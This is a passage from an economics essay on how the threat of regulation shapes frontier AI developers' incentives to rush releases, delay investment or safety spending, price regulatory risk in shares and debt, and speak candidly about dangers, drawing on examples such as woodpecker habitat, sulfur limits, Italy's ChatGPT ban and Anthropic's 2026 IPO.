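The clearest evidence of people hurrying to beat a rule comes from forestry. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and the US Endangered Species Act can bar landowners from cutting down trees where it lives. This gave some owners a reason to destroy the bird's potential habitat before it could move in. In a 2003 paper on forest plots in North Carolina, Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found that owners whose land was closer to known woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger.

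Firms do not always respond this strongly. When Congress passed limits on sulfur pollution from power plants in 1990, owners of high-sulfur coal had several years to sell more of it before the limits applied. In a 2014 paper, Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf found that coal prices fell during this period, as one would expect if owners were trying to sell their coal early, but found no evidence that power plants used more high-sulfur coal.

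In a 2000 paper comparing countries, Henning Bohn and Robert Deacon found that those where owners were more likely to lose their property cut down more forest but extracted oil more slowly. Cutting and selling standing timber takes little upfront investment, while an oil company has to pay for exploration and wells before it earns anything.

AI developers are in both positions at different times. A company with a finished model is like the owner of standing timber, because it has already spent most of the money and can start selling in days. A company that has not yet built its next data center is more like the oil company. The same fear of new rules could therefore make a developer rush to release its current model and invest less in future ones.

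### When uncertainty makes a developer wait

A developer that hasn't spent its money may gain by waiting to see what the rules will be. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, which the developer can't recover, and Congress will settle the rules next year. The data center will be worth $20 billion under mild rules and $8 billion under strict ones, and both are equally likely.

If a developer has an even chance of gaining $10 billion under mild rules or losing $2 billion under strict ones, building now gains it $4 billion on average. Waiting a year and building only if the rules are mild is worth about $4.5 billion today at a 10% discount rate. Waiting is better because the developer avoids the loss under strict rules.

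The advantage of waiting is small, though, and a rival can easily remove it. If there is more than a 12% chance that a rival will take the market during that year, the developer is better off building at once. Frontier AI developers face several strong rivals, so they probably have much less freedom to wait than a local monopoly would. Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion found in a 2016 paper that American companies do invest less when government policy is uncertain, especially if they can't easily reverse their investments.

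Waiting also saves less money once a developer has signed long contracts. Zvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, or roughly $45 billion to $64 billion a year, mostly under agreements it can't cancel. If Anthropic paused for three months, it would still have to pay most of the bill.

A company can also delay a release in one market while going ahead elsewhere. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would keep its next multimodal Llama model, which could handle images as well as text, out of the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. It released the model in other countries and did not have to slow down its research.

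Uncertainty about future rules can also delay spending on safety. A developer that expects Congress to require a system for detecting misuse may put off buying a $100 million one in case the law requires a different design. Officials could reduce this problem by promising to accept any system that meets a published standard, even if they later tighten the rules for new systems.

### Risks that care can lower

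In the calculations so far, *λ* stays the same whatever the developer does. If officials act mainly against careless companies, a developer can lower *λ* by being careful, so regulatory risk encourages caution.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and faces a 20% risk each year of losing all future profit. Three months of tests would pay for themselves if they permanently lowered that risk to 18%, even if they prevented no accidents. If they lowered it to 10%, the project would be worth about $48 billion, accounting for the delay, compared with $33 billion without the tests. A modest reduction in risk is worth a lot because it protects every later year of profit.

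However, new laws tend to cover a whole industry, and Congress may pass one because of an accident at a single company. With five developers, the risk of a harsh law might fall from 20% to 15% if they all ran the tests, but only to 19% if one did. That developer's project would then be worth $32 billion, slightly less than if it had skipped the tests. All five would be better off if they all ran the tests, with each project worth $38 billion, but none has a reason to run them alone.

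General talk of a crackdown threatens careful and careless developers equally, so it gives them a reason to hurry but no reason to be more careful. Licensing can avoid this problem because officials can revoke one company's license for breaking the rules without punishing the others.

### How investors price the risk

If investors expect regulation to reduce a developer's profits, they should pay less for its shares. But the share price also depends on the profits they expect and the return they want, so the price alone doesn't show how much regulatory risk they see. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale in November valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. An investor who wanted a 10% return might pay that for steady profits of $150 billion a year with no regulatory risk, or for $450 billion a year with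 a 20% chance each year of losing everything.

The June order did not deter investors for long. While the restrictions were in force, the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026), "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk". Yet private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and its value rose by more than half within six months. Its revenue was growing very fast over that period, and nobody knows what the shares would have been worth without the order.

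The yield on Anthropic's debt gives a rough upper limit on the risk that lenders see. Zvi puts the yield on its junior debt, which the company repays after its other borrowing, at around 8.5%. Even if that entire yield were compensation for default, and lenders expected to recover nothing, they could not think a default was more than about 8% likely each year. They therefore can't expect a 20% yearly chance of an official shutdown after which they would recover nothing. They could still expect a 20% chance of a milder one, because Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, enough to keep paying its lenders for some time after losing a license.

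Economists often measure the effect of a rule by looking at how share prices move on the day officials announce it. This method works badly for frontier AI because Anthropic's shares have traded only since 19 November, OpenAI is still private, and the shares of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta reflect many other businesses. If AI models made up a tenth of a company's value, and a new law cut the value of those models by 10%, the company's shares should fall by 1%. If investors already thought the law 80% likely, the shares should fall by only 0.2% on the day it passed, far less than they move on an ordinary day.

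Sudden restrictions are easier to study because investors have no time to adjust beforehand. In a 2023 paper, Jeremy Bertomeu, Yupeng Lin, Yibin Liu and Zhenghui Ni studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which took effect without warning that spring and lasted about four weeks. Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI had share returns about 9% lower during the ban than less exposed ones. The gap is surprisingly large for such a short ban, and could partly reflect other differences between the companies. It also measures the harm to businesses that might use AI, and the harm to OpenAI could have been quite different because Italy was only one of its many markets.

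The days after the 2026 midterm elections show how hard it is to separate the effect of regulation from that of other news. On 5 November, two days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers then discussed valuing Anthropic at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, about 14% less than their earlier range of $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion. In the simple formula with *r* at 10%, a rise in *λ* from zero to 1.6% a year would be enough to explain the 14% drop.

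But Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a reprint of a CBS News story, attributes that autumn's swings in AI shares to worries about debt as well as a possible Democratic crackdown. Two weeks after the drop, Anthropic sold its shares at a price that again valued it at $1.5 trillion. The election result had not changed, so fear of regulation probably explains only part of the drop.

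### Whether punishment discourages candor

A developer might say less about the dangers of its models if speaking openly made official action more likely. In the example with $10 billion of yearly profit, a public warning that raised *λ* from 20% to 22% would cost the developer about $2.1 billion in value. The developer would therefore have a financial reason to keep quiet, even if its managers believed the warning.

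Anthropic has experienced this kind of hostility. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about optimism and appropriate fear of AI. Investor.bg's *Докато се бори с конкуренцията от OpenAI* recounts that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded by accusing the company of spreading fear to win regulation that would favor it. The Pentagon banned Anthropic's products the next year. Nolan reports that a federal district court found that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech, but the ruling came six months after the ban and did not restore its military contracts.

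Anthropic has continued to speak out despite this pressure. Stanciuc reports that the company expects to keep doing so on AI policy, and its chief executive has called on the industry to slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law encourages such warnings, because a company selling shares can get into legal trouble for hiding a danger from buyers.

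However, Anthropic is a poor test of how other developers would react. It has built its reputation on talking about safety, so it would lose more than most by saying less about it. If a developer drops a worrying paragraph from a report, the public can't tell. Even Anthropic is guarded. It tells investors that "concerns have been raised" about existential risk, both inside and outside the company, but not how likely its managers think a catastrophe is. It may have chosen that wording to avoid offending officials, but it could just as easily have wanted to reassure investors.

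Competition can discourage developers from being candid even when officials don't punish them for it. Investor.bg quotes Anthropic's argument for SB 53, California's transparency law, that without such rules developers would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. A law that makes every developer publish the same kinds of information removes the advantage of saying less and makes it harder for officials to single out one company for what it discloses.

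Companies can be open with a regulator even when it enforces its rules strictly. In a 2008 paper, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency if the agency had recently inspected or penalized them, and if it offered them immunity for the violations they disclosed. American aviation has had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid having their license suspended, and the reports go to NASA instead of the agency that enforces the rules.

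Leniency for AI developers that promptly report flaws would also have to exclude deliberate violations. Otherwise, a developer could skip its tests and then escape punishment by filing a report. Immunity for reports would not cover an executive who tells the public that AI development is moving too fast, because saying so is not a violation. That executive would have to rely on the courts, as Anthropic did.
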